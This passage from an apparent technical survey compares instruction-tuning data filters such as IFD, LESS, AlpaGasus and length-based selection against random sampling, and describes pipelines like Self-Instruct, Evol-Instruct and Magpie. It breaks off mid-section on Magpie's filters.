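A different filter scores best in each of the three pools, and the best and worst filters are always less than a point apart. With 10,000 pairs from Dolly, students trained on filtered data had an average accuracy on the seven tasks within about a third of a point of students trained on random samples.

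The comparison can't isolate the effect of who wrote the pairs, because the pools differ so much in size. A selection of 10,000 pairs is two thirds of Dolly, a fifth of Alpaca and a twentieth of Evol. Any two selections of 10,000 from Dolly share at least 5,000 pairs, which leaves a filter little room to do better or worse than a random sample. The experiment gives no sign that filters fail on model-written pairs in particular, but it is a weak test of that. The models that wrote these pairs also date from 2022 and 2023.

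### What scoring costs

Filters are supposed to save compute, so Diddee and Ippolito also estimated the cost of scoring each pool. They assumed a rented machine with eight GPUs at about $8 an hour, plus OpenAI's fees for AlpaGasus. Drawing a random sample or sorting by length costs almost nothing.

| Pool | AlpaGasus | Deita | IFD | Training on the full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly (15,000 pairs) | $3.70 | $9.98 | $32.07 | $5.20 |
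| Alpaca (52,000) | $12.66 | $33.80 | $111.15 | $15.60 |
| FLAN (88,000) | $21.46 | $57.20 | $188.20 | $28.60 |
| Evol (200,000) | $50.00 | $130.00 | $427.00 | $216.00 |

Scoring with IFD cost two to seven times as much as training on the whole pool. Scoring with Deita was cheaper than full training only on Evol. Scoring with AlpaGasus was always cheaper, but training on the 10,000 pairs selected from Alpaca adds about $3, which brings the total to roughly the cost of full training.

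The cost argument is strongest against IFD as Diddee and Ippolito ran it, and newer versions have weakened it. Superfiltering, for example, cuts scoring time sharply by using GPT-2. A developer who trains many students can also reuse one set of scores, and few developers would mind paying $100 for a filter that produced a better assistant. The more serious problem is that paying for filtering didn't reliably produce a better student than a free random sample did.

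### Six filters on two much larger pools

Xia and colleagues suspected that filters look good partly because researchers test them on small pools from a single source, so they used two large pools. OpenHermes 2.5 has more than a million pairs, most of them model-written, from 16 sources. WildChat contains real users' conversations with ChatGPT, and they used the roughly 440,000 in English. GPT-3.5 wrote about three quarters of the responses in the full WildChat collection, and GPT-4 wrote the rest. Both pools are therefore largely synthetic, at least in their responses.

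They selected 10,000 examples from each pool with six filters and trained Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B on each selection and on five random samples. The filters were LESS, IFD, SelectIT, cross-entropy, DiverseEvol and ZIP. Cross-entropy keeps the pairs with the highest loss, DiverseEvol repeatedly adds the pairs farthest from those already chosen, and ZIP adds pairs that make the set hard to compress, since repetitive text compresses well. Each score below is the average of six results, one each from BBH, GSM8K, HumanEval and MMLU and two from IFEval, which has a strict and a loose score.

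| Selection | Qwen2, OpenHermes | Qwen2, WildChat | Llama3, OpenHermes | Llama3, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, average of five | 58.1 | 59.2 | 53.0 | 53.4 |
| Random, lowest and highest | 57.0, 59.3 | 58.5, 59.6 | 51.6, 54.0 | 52.8, 54.4 |
| LESS | 55.5 | 53.8 | 50.8 | 53.5 |
| IFD | 55.1 | 57.4 | 48.7 | 53.1 |
| SelectIT | 58.0 | 58.7 | 51.8 | 51.2 |
| Cross-entropy | 54.0 | 60.4 | 47.6 | 54.1 |
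| DiverseEvol | 59.6 | 59.7 | 53.5 | 52.1 |
| ZIP | 58.8 | 60.5 | 52.9 | 54.6 |
| Token length | 58.2 | 58.6 | 56.2 | 55.5 |
| Full pool | 59.7 | 61.7 | 57.2 | 54.6 |

Across 24 comparisons (six filters, two pools and two students), the filter beat all five random samples in 5 and did worse than all five in 10. A filter that chose no better than chance would beat all five about one time in six, or 4 times in 24, and lose to all five equally often. Luck could therefore explain the wins, but there are too many losses for luck to explain. ZIP looked best on WildChat, where it beat every random sample for both students. With 50,000 pairs instead of 10,000, it still beat every random sample for Qwen2 but lost to every one for Llama3.

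Xia and colleagues also ran a Mann-Whitney test, which ranks two groups of scores together to check whether one group tends to rank higher. The lowest p-value for any filter was 0.30, far from significant. But they seem to have ranked scores from different benchmarks together, which weakens this evidence. A GSM8K score near 80 outranks an IFEval score near 35 whether or not a filter adds a point to both. The spread of scores across the five random samples is a better guide.

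The table doesn't settle how well filters work in general, because the experiment leaves out every method that relies on a stronger outside model. Scoring a million pairs that way costs too much. This excludes AlpaGasus and Deita, and Deita was the one filter that had consistently beaten random selection on AlpacaEval. Xia and colleagues also dropped NUGGETS when they found that it would need more than 2,000 hours on 40 GPUs, and they had to adapt some of the filters they did run. LESS is meant to select pairs that help with a known task, but they gave it 1,000 random pairs from the pool as its target, so its poor results are weak evidence of how it performs in its intended use. In their table for 50,000 WildChat pairs, the Llama3 results for LESS, IFD and SelectIT match the 10,000-pair results to the last digit, which looks like a copying error.

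### Clusters and token length

Some filters did worse than random sampling because their selections were skewed. The examples IFD selected from OpenHermes had instructions averaging only 42 tokens. Qwen2 trained on them had the best HumanEval score in the experiment (68.5), but its MMLU score fell from 70.2 before tuning to 56.7.

Xia and colleagues tested whether variety would help. They clustered OpenHermes with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby embeddings, and took the highest-scoring pairs from each cluster instead of from the whole pool.

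| Filter | Qwen2, whole pool | Qwen2, by cluster | Llama3, whole pool | Llama3, by cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LESS | 55.5 | 56.4 | 50.8 | 51.3 |
| IFD | 55.1 | 54.6 | 48.7 | 51.1 |
| SelectIT | 58.0 | 58.0 | 51.8 | 51.6 |
| Cross-entropy | 54.0 | 57.2 | 47.6 | 52.5 |

Clustering mostly reversed the harm caused by selecting on the filters' scores. It helped the weakest filters most, adding up to 4.9 points for cross-entropy with Llama3. But none of the eight clustered selections beat the average random sample, which scored 58.1 for Qwen2 and 53.0 for Llama3.

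Xia and colleagues got the best results with the simplest rule, which took the longest examples from each cluster, in proportion to the cluster's size. For Llama3, this beat the random average by 3.2 points on OpenHermes and 2.2 on WildChat, and beat every random sample on both. For Qwen2, it was level with random selection on OpenHermes and slightly worse on WildChat. With 50,000 pairs, Llama3's advantage on WildChat fell to 1.3 points, and on OpenHermes one random sample beat the long examples, 55.6 to 55.4. Ten thousand long examples contain more training tokens than ten thousand random ones, so the gain may not come from better selection.

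### Why a random sample is hard to beat

A random sample keeps the pool's mixture. Suppose 5% of a pool is code. A random sample of $n$ pairs will contain about $0.05n$ code pairs, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{n \times 0.05 \times 0.95}$$

If 5% of a pool is code, a random sample of 10,000 pairs will contain about 500 code pairs, with a standard deviation of 22. The sample will also roughly preserve the share of every other topic, format and response length, including ones nobody has measured. A filter may not, because every score favors some kinds of text. AlpaGasus, for example, dropped more of Alpaca's coding pairs than a random sample would have.

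Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, measured how well a selection keeps the mixture. They sorted each pool into clusters and compared $P(j)$, the share of the pool in cluster $j$, with $Q(j)$, the share of the selection in that cluster. Their measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, where $M$ is the average of $P$ and $Q$:

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j P(j) \log \frac{P(j)}{M(j)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_j Q(j) \log \frac{Q(j)}{M(j)}$$

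The divergence is zero when the selection has the same cluster mixture as the pool. If the pool is split evenly between two clusters, the divergence is about 0.10 for a selection split 90/10 and below 0.0001 for one split 51/49.

Pandia and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on subsets of three multiple-choice question sets, selecting between 1% and 75% of each set either at random or by one of five difficulty scores. Random selection always gave the lowest divergence from the full set and often the highest accuracy. Across methods and subset sizes, the rank correlation between divergence and accuracy was between −0.71 and −0.90. These figures somewhat overstate the link, because a 75% subset both resembles the full set more closely and provides more training data than a 1% subset, whichever method selects it.

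They tested coverage alone more directly by making as many clusters as the budget allowed pairs and taking one random pair from each. On the multiple-choice sets, where random samples already cover the pool well, this did about as well as random selection. They then tried it on 50,000 pairs from Tülu 3, an instruction set that mixes many kinds of task, with OLMo 2 7B as the student. Across three benchmarks and five budgets, coverage beat random selection in 11 of 15 comparisons, usually by a point or so on MMLU and BBH, and tied in one. But with 5% of the data, it scored 31.8 on HumanEval, compared with 36.5 for random selection. Choosing purely for difficulty did much worse at the smallest budget, where the student trained on the 1% of pairs with the highest perplexity scored 11.5 on BBH, compared with 47.4 for random selection. Taking the highest-perplexity pairs from each cluster was no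 better than taking random ones, which agrees with what Xia and colleagues found on OpenHermes.

### When the pool's mixture is wrong

Keeping the mixture helps only if the mixture is good. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a pool of 5.8 million examples that is badly unbalanced because most of it comes from FLAN and OpenOrca. They selected 10,000 examples at a time and trained Llama 2 7B on them. For random selection, they averaged the results over three separately drawn samples. The table shows three of their seven tests and the average of all seven. In SQuAD, the answers are short and copied from a passage.

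| Selection from 5.8 million | GSM8K | SQuAD | AlpacaEval | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.4 | 83.6 | 15.1 | 40.7 |
| Random, equal shares from each source | 16.5 | 78.0 | 29.0 | 41.1 |
| IFD | 13.0 | 46.6 | 44.6 | 35.8 |
| RDS+ | 33.9 | 88.5 | 53.5 | 50.5 |

Taking equal shares from each source nearly doubled the AlpacaEval score and lowered the SQuAD score, with little effect on the average. IFD selected open-ended requests, which raised the AlpacaEval score even more but lowered the SQuAD score so much that its average fell below random selection's. Whether a filter beats random selection thus depends partly on how many short-answer tests the researchers include. IFD also did worse on this pool than on a 200,000-example sample of it, where its average was 38.7. Ten thousand examples are the top 5% of the smaller pool but less than the top 0.2% of the larger one,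 and the most extreme scores may reflect oddities more than quality.

RDS+ did far better than random selection, but it used examples of each test's task. It selects the pairs whose hidden states in the pretrained model are most similar to those of the target examples, and Ivison and colleagues built a separate training set for every benchmark. When they built one set of hundreds of thousands to millions of examples for all seven tests, RDS+ beat random selection at equal compute by about two points on average. That is still one of the few gains at the scale developers use, but most of the ten-point lead in the table came from knowing the test in advance.

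*A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, which also covers filters with a known target, likewise reports that no method is best in every setting. Gradient-based filters often did best on average at small budgets, but their advantage shrank as the budget grew. In some settings, even these filters did not improve on the untuned model. Similarly, TACS clearly beat random selection only on TyDiQA.

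### Newer gains and missing baselines

Both 2024 replications used student models that are now old, and later papers have reported gains on newer ones. How much these gains mean depends on the baseline. A random baseline is the easiest to add because it requires no scoring, but a single random sample isn't enough, because the best and worst of Xia and colleagues' five random samples were between 1.0 and 2.4 points apart.

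| Study | Students | Random baseline | Filter compared with random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | average of ten runs | lower loss, but only slightly when the pool and target share a source |
| Ivison and colleagues | mainly Llama 2 7B | average of three samples | RDS+ well ahead with a known target, IFD behind |
| Mirza and colleagues | five models, up to 10 billion parameters | yes, with no repeated draws described | ahead on 13 benchmarks, level on MT-Bench, no gain on a lopsided pool |
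| Pandia and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B | average of several runs | difficulty scores often behind, coverage level or slightly ahead |
| Han and Huang | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B | only in the medical test | ahead in the medical test, unknown elsewhere |

LASER, the method of Mirza and colleagues, is probably the strongest case for filtering for general use, because it beat random samples at every budget from 1,000 to 100,000 pairs. It also fixes the share of each task type, so it doesn't lose the mixture of tasks as IFD does. But LASER did not beat random selection on the lopsided pool, even after restoring the balance of tasks, and the mixture explanation doesn't easily account for that.

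Han and Huang's main tables, from April 2026, don't include a random sample, and Jiang and colleagues included random samples only in a side experiment with an older student model. Beating the full pool is weak evidence for a filter on newer models too. *H-MSAE (2026)* introduces another filter and compares it with others at choosing 50,000 of Tülu 3's 939,000 pairs for Qwen3-8B-Instruct. It reports the best combined scores for its own filter, but at least seven of the selections scored higher than the full pool.

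Some newer methods search for a good training set by trial and error, and these need a tougher baseline. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning (2026)* presents AutoSelection, which runs up to 15 full evaluations and keeps the best set it finds. Three searches for Qwen2.5-1.5B scored from 41.69 to 42.28, while the strongest rival method scored 40.54. A single lucky run is therefore unlikely to explain the gain, but every search benefits from luck by keeping the best of many attempts, at least if the tests that guide the search also produce the final score. Xia and colleagues' five random samples from OpenHermes had a standard deviation of 0.8 points for Qwen2, and the best of 15 such samples would beat the average one by about 1.4 points. A fair test of AutoSelection would give random selection 15 attempts as well.

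## How much of a filter's gain comes from length or variety?

A filter can outperform random sampling even if it doesn't identify good answers. It may favor long responses, which give the student model more text to learn from and teach it to write the long answers that judges prefer. The selected data may also cover more kinds of task than a random sample does. Length and variety are easy to measure, so researchers can check whether a filter adds anything beyond them.

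### The longest responses

Two papers from February 2024 select pairs by response length alone. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 Alpaca pairs with the longest responses. GPT-4 compared this model's answers with those of a model trained on LIMA's 1,000 curated pairs, and preferred the long-response model's in 46.3% of comparisons and the LIMA model's in 28.3%. The long-response model also beat one trained on the 1,000 pairs that ChatGPT had graded highest. ChatGPT had given most of the long-response pairs a score of only 3.5, so the AlpaGasus filter would have dropped them.

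The gain over 1,000 randomly chosen pairs depends heavily on the pool. In the table, Google's PaLM 2 made the head-to-head comparisons and GPT-4 graded the MT-Bench answers.

| Pool | Longest better | Neither | Random better | MT-Bench, longest | MT-Bench, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 72.1% | 18.0% | 9.9% | 3.96 | 3.74 |
| WizardLM | 39.7% | 29.1% | 31.2% | 4.27 | 4.03 |
| OpenHermes | 84.3% | 10.4% | 5.3% | 4.18 | 4.06 |

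The lead is small on WizardLM, probably because WizardLM responses, unlike Alpaca's, are typically long already. On MT-Bench, where the judge grades each answer by itself, training on the longest responses gains only 0.1 to 0.2 points in any pool.

*Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Shen, 2024) compared the same rule with selection by ChatGPT's grades and with a diversity rule that takes the same number of pairs from each of 100 clusters. GPT-4 judged each Llama-2-7B student against one trained on a random sample of the same size, and a score above 1 means the student won more often than it lost.

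| Pool and budget | Diversity | ChatGPT's grades | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 1,000 | 0.89 | 1.10 | 1.46 |
| Alpaca, 9,000 | 1.04 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| WizardLM, 4,200 | 1.01 | 1.09 | 1.14 |
| Dolly, 1,000 | 1.11 | 0.98 | 1.28 |
| Dolly, 3,000 | 0.98 | 1.16 | 1.25 |

The longest responses did best in every row. On seven tests of knowledge and reasoning that don't use a judge, the student trained on Alpaca's longest responses averaged 49.9, compared with 47.9 for random pairs and 48.1 for the pairs ChatGPT chose. That advantage may be real, but it is far smaller than the one in GPT-4's judgments.

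### Judge bias and extra training signal

Longer responses can raise a student's score in two ways. A thousand long responses hold much more training signal than a thousand typical ones, which makes the student a better assistant. They also teach the student to write longer answers, which judges reward even when the answers are no better.

Zhao and colleagues tried to rule out judge bias. They stopped the competing students from ending an answer before 150 tokens, and the judges still preferred the student trained on long responses. This is a weak test, because a model forced to write past its natural stopping point will probably add padding. They then prompted Mistral-7B students to write answers of similar length. The student trained on long responses averaged 184 tokens and the one trained on all of Alpaca averaged 197, and the judges again preferred the student trained on long responses.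 In 71% of 425 judgments, people told to ignore length preferred Llama-2-7B trained on the longest responses to the same model trained on the full pool. None of these checks included a student trained on random pairs, so they give little evidence of how much better the length rule is than random selection.

Shen read 50 comparisons in which GPT-4 had preferred the answer from the student trained on long responses to the answer from the student trained on the full data. In 33 of them, both answers met the request about equally well and GPT-4 chose the more detailed one, a choice Shen agreed with. In 4, GPT-4 chose a worse answer because it was more detailed. Shen takes this 8% error rate as a sign that the judge is reliable, but about two thirds of the wins still depended on detail. When Shen told GPT-4 not to let length influence it, 94% of its verdicts stayed the same, so either length had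 mattered little before or the instruction did not remove the bias.

The length-controlled win rate estimates the bias from data instead. In simplified form, the regression that Dubois and colleagues fit is

$$P(\text{win}) = \text{logistic}\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\theta$ combines the effects of the model and the difficulty of the instruction, and $\Delta$ is how much longer the student's answer is than the reference answer. $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of these length differences, and $\phi$ is how strongly the judge rewards length. The tanh function levels off, so a very long answer gains little over a long one. If $\theta = -0.3$, $\phi = 1$, and the student's answers are one standard deviation longer than the reference, the predicted win rate is 61%. Setting $\Delta$ to zero lowers it to 43%, so the student wins most comparisons only because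 its answers are longer.

This correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. The corrected score still depends on length, since asking Claude 2.1 for detailed rather than concise answers raised its corrected win rate from 18.2% to 30.3%. The correction may also remove some real benefit, because people sometimes want the extra detail.

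In Diddee and Ippolito's length-controlled comparison, the longest responses did not consistently beat random samples. Much of the large advantage that Zhao et al. and Shen report therefore probably comes from the judge's preference for length.

### Response length under a fixed token budget

Length-controlled scoring adjusts for the judge's bias toward long responses, but training on longer pairs still takes more compute than training on the same number of shorter ones. A test of whether length helps for the same compute has to fix the number of tokens instead of the number of pairs.

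Necula and colleagues did this in October 2026 with their thirds of equal token count. They trained Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Instructions and FLAN, two collections of older tasks, and tested four measures:

- **Length** is the number of tokens in the whole pair.
- **Response ratio** is the number of response tokens divided by the number of prompt tokens.
- **Alignment** is the similarity between the embeddings of the prompt and the response.
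- **Semantic density** is higher when the response uses rarer words.

Response ratio was the most reliable of the four. Across both models and both collections, the third of the data with the highest ratios gave the lowest perplexity on held-out pairs. Alignment also looked good on Natural Instructions, but on FLAN the middle third did better than the top third.

Necula and colleagues suspected that alignment was partly a proxy for response ratio. On Natural Instructions, 49% of the pairs with the highest response ratios were also in the top third for alignment. On FLAN, 20% were in the top third and 49% were in the middle third, which had produced the best results. When they removed the pairs with the highest ratios from FLAN, sorted the rest by alignment and trained again, the middle third lost its advantage. When they instead removed the most aligned pairs and sorted the rest by response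 ratio, the results barely changed. This suggests that response ratio predicts the results independently of alignment, while much of alignment's apparent value came from response ratio. Alignment may still have some predictive value, because the most aligned third did best once the high-ratio pairs were removed.

Their explanation is that pairs with high ratios have more answer to learn from, and the token counts support it. The median FLAN pair in the top third by response ratio has a prompt of 44 tokens and an answer of 24.5. In the other two thirds, the medians are 113.5 and 3. By these medians, about 36% of the tokens in the top third count toward the loss, compared with less than 3% in the rest. Since the thirds have equal total tokens, the top third has far more supervised tokens. The experiment is good evidence that short prompts with full answers use compute efficiently, but it doesn't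 show that their answers are better token for token. Testing that would require thirds with equal numbers of response tokens.

Necula and colleagues also ran each condition with only one random seed, on 10% samples of the two collections, and used LoRA rather than full training. The LLM judge's grades barely differed between the thirds, so the evidence for response ratio comes mainly from perplexity. Both collections contain many one-word answers, which are much rarer in modern synthetic pools, so response ratio may matter less in those pools.

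A pair's total length was a poor guide. On FLAN, 85.5% of the pairs with the highest response ratios were in the shortest third by total length. A long review with a one-word label, for example, makes a long pair but gives a model almost nothing to learn from.

### Length hidden inside other scores

A filter can select by length even when its score isn't meant to measure length. In *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied filters that keep the most natural responses, meaning those to which a model assigns the highest average log-probability and so the lowest perplexity. Four reasoning models wrote 20 answers to each of 800 math problems, and the student model, Qwen3-4B, scored them. All four filters they tried favored answers with long reasoning steps.

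The first token of a step is usually hard to predict because the reasoning could go in several directions. This lowers the average log-probability more in a short step, which has fewer other tokens to offset it. For example, the eight-token step "But again, only some cases are covered" begins with a log-probability of −6.69 and averages −2.15. A 67-token step that also starts with "But again" begins with −5.48 but averages −0.41. Without their first tokens, the averages are about −1.51 and −0.33, so the gap shrinks from 1.74 to 1.17.

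Leaving the first token of every step out of the average improved the students' accuracy by about 6% over the best earlier filter of this kind. Using a regression to subtract the effect of step length improved it by about 9%. Filters that instead keep the responses with the highest perplexity should favor short text for the same reason. That may help explain why selecting Alpaca pairs by GPT-2's perplexity did so much worse than random selection.

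Gradient-based filters can also shift length. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) examines selection from about 155,000 preference pairs, in which people chose the better of two responses. People had preferred the shorter response in 40.3% of all pairs. That share was 80.6% in the 10% of pairs kept by TracIn, a filter that compares training gradients much as LESS does, and 39.9% in a random 10%. The data is for preference training rather than instruction tuning, but the result shows that a filter that never measures length can still greatly change how often the shorter response is the preferred one.

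Some filters include length on purpose. Shang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder The Better*, keep 5% of Alpaca in three stages: a reward model drops the worst pairs, a score for the difficulty of the task halves what remains, and a score for difficulty "extraneous" to the task halves it again. Part of this last score is

$$\frac{L_{\text{inst}} + L_{\text{resp}} - L_{\min}}{L_{\max} - L_{\min}} + \frac{L_{\text{resp}}}{L_{\text{inst}}}$$

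where $L_{\text{inst}}$ and $L_{\text{resp}}$ are the lengths of the instruction and the response, and $L_{\min}$ and $L_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest combined lengths in the pool. The first term can't exceed 1, but a 200-token response to a 10-token instruction adds 20 through the second. As written, the formula mostly measures response ratio. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the filter's student beat the full-data student in 83.1% of comparisons, while AlpaGasus's choices won 82.4% and a random sample 73.2%. Shang and colleagues did not compare it with the longest responses, so it is unclear whether the other parts of the filter add anything.

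### Measuring variety

Variety is harder to define than length. Most researchers measure it with distances between embeddings, but *#InsTag* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) uses tags. ChatGPT tagged the intentions behind each query without a fixed list to choose from, producing more than 100,000 different tags. The researchers dropped the rare ones, merged those that differed only in form or meant nearly the same thing, and combined those that almost always occurred together, which left about 6,600. They define a dataset's diversity as the share of these tags it covers and its complexity as the average number of tags per query.

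To choose 6,000 pairs from a pool of 306,000, they sorted the pairs by number of tags and went down the list, taking a pair only if it had a tag not yet covered on that pass. At the end of the list, they began a new pass. The selected pairs covered every tag and averaged 16.6 tags each, compared with 4.5 in the pool. A 13-billion-parameter LLaMA trained on them scored 6.44 on MT-Bench, slightly above the 6.39 of Vicuna, which was trained on 125,000 conversations.

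Lu and colleagues then varied diversity and complexity separately, always with 6,000 pairs. With full coverage, scores tended to rise with the average number of tags, and all ten selections beat a random sample. With the average number of tags held near 5, scores rose with coverage overall but were roughly flat between 50% and 90%. The random sample already covered 71.9% of the tags and did about as well as a selection built to cover 70%. Variety therefore gave little advantage over random selection until coverage was nearly complete. Part of the gain from complexity may come from length, since longer conversations have more queries to tag.

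*MADS* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's internal activity as the labels. A tag is a group of neurons that respond strongly to the same token. The filter picks instructions to cover as many tags as possible, preferring those that have many. Four larger models trained on the 15% of Alpaca-GPT4 selected this way did 2.5% better on average than when trained on the full pool. An instruction's tags come from all its tokens, so here too long instructions tend to have more tags.

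### When the top scores leave out a topic

Selecting only the highest-scoring pairs can remove a whole kind of task. Suppose a pool has eight pairs with these quality scores, and the budget is four:

| Topic | Scores |
|---|---|
| Writing | 9.2, 9.0, 8.8, 8.7 |
| Factual questions | 8.1, 7.4 |
| Code | 7.9, 7.0 |

The four highest scores all belong to writing pairs, so the student would be trained on no code or factual questions. Taking the best two writing pairs and the best pair from each of the other topics lowers the average score only from 8.93 to 8.55. Selecting by length can cause the same problem. Shen found that four verbs, "write", "generate", "create" and "compose", account for 70% of the instructions among the thousand Alpaca pairs with the longest responses.

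Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning*, balance the two goals with a method called QDIT. They measure how well a selection $A$ represents the pool $V$ by finding, for every pair in the pool, the most similar selected pair, and adding up these similarities:

$$d(A) = \sum_{v \in V} \max_{a \in A} \text{sim}(a, v)$$

QDIT builds the selection one pair at a time, each time adding the pair with the highest value of

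$$(1-\alpha)\, d(a \mid A) + \alpha\, q(a)$$

where $d(a \mid A)$ is how much pair $a$ would raise $d$, $q(a)$ is its quality score, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them.

Suppose two pairs in the example have a similarity of 0.8 if they share a topic and 0.1 if they don't. After QDIT takes the best writing pair, a second writing pair would raise $d$ by 0.2, while the first factual question would raise it by 1.6. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the second-best writing pair scores 4.60 and the best factual question scores 4.85. QDIT therefore takes the question, then the best code pair, before returning to writing. With $\alpha = 0.9$, it takes all four writing pairs.

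Bukharin and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on selections from five data pools. A reward model or ChatGPT scored the data for quality, and Claude 2 compared each trained model with one trained on all of Alpaca. The last three columns cover only the 10% of test prompts on which the trained model did worst.

| Pool (budget) | Random | Quality only | QDIT | Random, worst tenth | Quality only, worst tenth | QDIT, worst tenth |
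|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat (10,000) | 1.138 | 1.224 | 1.226 | 1.074 | 1.175 | 1.280 |
| LMSYS-Chat (10,000) | 1.113 | 1.198 | 1.224 | 1.057 | 1.052 | 1.149 |
| Mixed (10,000) | 0.899 | 0.959 | 0.987 | 0.940 | 0.989 | 0.973 |
| Alpaca (3,000) | 0.929 | 0.920 | 1.026 | 0.931 | 0.873 | 0.924 |
| Dolly (1,000) | 0.640 | 0.710 | 0.739 | 0.632 | 0.681 | 0.742 |

On average, quality scores explain most of the gain over random selection in the three large pools, and variety adds at most 0.03. On Alpaca, selection beat a random sample only when it considered variety as well as quality. Variety helped more on the hardest prompts, where quality alone did worse than random selection in two pools. But the hardest tenth of the test set is only about 90 prompts, so a difference of 0.05 comes from four or five answers. Bukharin and colleagues did not control for the length of the students'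 answers either.

Task accuracy shows more clearly that ignoring variety hurts. The student trained on the highest-quality UltraChat pairs scored 17.0 on DROP, the reading test, compared with 26.2 for the random sample and 26.7 for QDIT. Averaged over six such tests, selecting for quality alone scored lower than random selection in three of the five pools, while QDIT did so only on Alpaca.

### What a new filter must beat

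These results suggest three baselines for any new filter:

- **A random sample**, drawn several times. Losing to it means that the filter's scores do not help.
- **The longest responses.** Losing to them suggests that the filter is an expensive way of measuring length. The comparison should include a budget in tokens as well as pairs, and at least one length-controlled or judge-free test.
- **A sample balanced by topic**, with random pairs from each cluster or source. Losing to it suggests that the filter's gain came from changing the mix of tasks.

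None of the three baselines needs a judge model or a trained scorer. Selecting for both length and balance can also help. When Zhao and colleagues took the longest responses from each source in OpenHermes instead of from the whole pool, the MT-Bench grade rose slightly, from 4.18 to 4.31 for Llama-2-7B and from 6.83 to 6.97 for Mistral-7B. Xia and colleagues' best rule for Llama3 similarly took the longest examples from each cluster. Few papers on filters include all three baselines.

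## How is synthetic instruction data made, and what would it mean for filtering to stack with it?

Most of the pools in the experiments so far are synthetic, and their makers had already filtered them before others tested selection methods on them. The benefit of a new filter depends partly on what the earlier ones removed. Four well-known pipelines show how developers generate instruction data and at which stages they discard some of it.

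### Self-Instruct: new tasks from a few seeds

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) started with a pool of 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. At each step they showed GPT-3, a pretrained model without instruction tuning, eight instructions from the pool and had it write more. To make the new instructions more varied, they combined six instructions written by people with two that GPT-3 had written earlier. GPT-3 then wrote an input and an output for each new instruction. For classification tasks it chose the label first, because when it wrote the inputs first, they tended to fit the same label.

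The main filter removes near-copies by adding a new instruction to the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every existing instruction is below 0.7. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. If that series has $l$ words and the texts have $m$ and $n$, the score is $2l/(m+n)$. "Write a short poem about the sea" and "Write a short story about the sea" share six of their seven words, which gives 0.86, so only one of them could join the pool. "Compose verses about the ocean" scores 0.33 against the poem request and could also join, although it means nearly the same thing. Simpler rules drop instructions that mention images, outputs that repeat the input, and examples with the same input but different outputs.

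None of these rules checks whether an answer is right. One of the researchers reviewed 200 examples and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were acceptable, and 54% of the examples had no fault. By that estimate, a perfect filter would have kept about 44,500 of the 82,439 examples. Instead of filtering, Wang and colleagues had the stronger text-davinci-003 rewrite every output, and GPT-3 did 10% better in human ratings after training on the new version. Adding more of the original data barely helped beyond 16,000 instructions.

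Alpaca follows the same recipe, except that text-davinci-003 wrote the instruction-response pairs from the start. So researchers have tested most filters on a pool with near-duplicates already removed but answers that no one had checked.

### Evol-Instruct: making instructions harder

*WizardLM* (2023) introduced Evol-Instruct, which starts from Alpaca's 52,000 instructions and has ChatGPT rewrite them over four rounds. Each rewrite uses one of six prompts, picked at random. Five ask for a harder version of the instruction, for example with an extra constraint, more reasoning steps, or a table or code to work on. The sixth asks for a new, rarer instruction on a similar subject. The prompts for harder versions allow only 10 to 20 extra words per rewrite, because training on a pool full of extremely complex instructions would produce a worse model. ChatGPT then answers the new instructions.

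A rewritten instruction fails if ChatGPT judges it equivalent to the original, if it copies phrases such as "given prompt" from the rewriting prompt, or if the answer to it contains only punctuation and common words such as "the". It also fails if the answer contains "sorry" and has fewer than 80 words, which suggests that ChatGPT couldn't handle the request. Failed rewrites are discarded, and the original instructions go back into the pool for another try in the next round.

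These rules rejected only roughly 5% of the rewrites, since four rounds without failures would have produced about 260,000 instructions and the actual pool had 250,000. The "sorry" rule also makes the pool's difficulty depend on its teacher, because it removes questions that ChatGPT declines to answer but keeps those it answers fluently and wrongly.

The WizardLM team compared a student trained on 70,000 of their pairs with Vicuna, a model trained on 70,000 conversations that users had shared. ChatGPT had written the answers in both sets, so the main difference was who wrote the questions. Human raters favored the WizardLM student by 12.4 points on the team's own test set and by 3.8 on Vicuna's. The team didn't test the rules on their own.

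### Magpie: an empty user turn

Chat models read conversations in a fixed template, in which special markers show where each turn begins and ends. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-3-Instruct only the marker that opens the user's turn, and the model continued with a plausible user question. They then sent the question back as a normal prompt to get an answer. The method needs no seed tasks. Its success is a little surprising, because the loss in instruction tuning usually ignores the user's words. Xu and colleagues suspect that models memorize something about the instructions anyway, but they leave the question open.

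Xu and colleagues used Magpie to generate three million pairs with the 8-billion-parameter Llama and one million with the 70-billion-parameter one. They also ran Self-Instruct with the 8-billion-parameter model and trained students on 100,000 unfiltered pairs from each method. On AlpacaEval, the Magpie student had a length-controlled win rate of 20.2% against GPT-4 Turbo, and the Self-Instruct student had 7.2%. They attribute the gap to Self-Instruct's seeds, which they say limit the variety of the instructions.

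Magpie's filters combine several scores:

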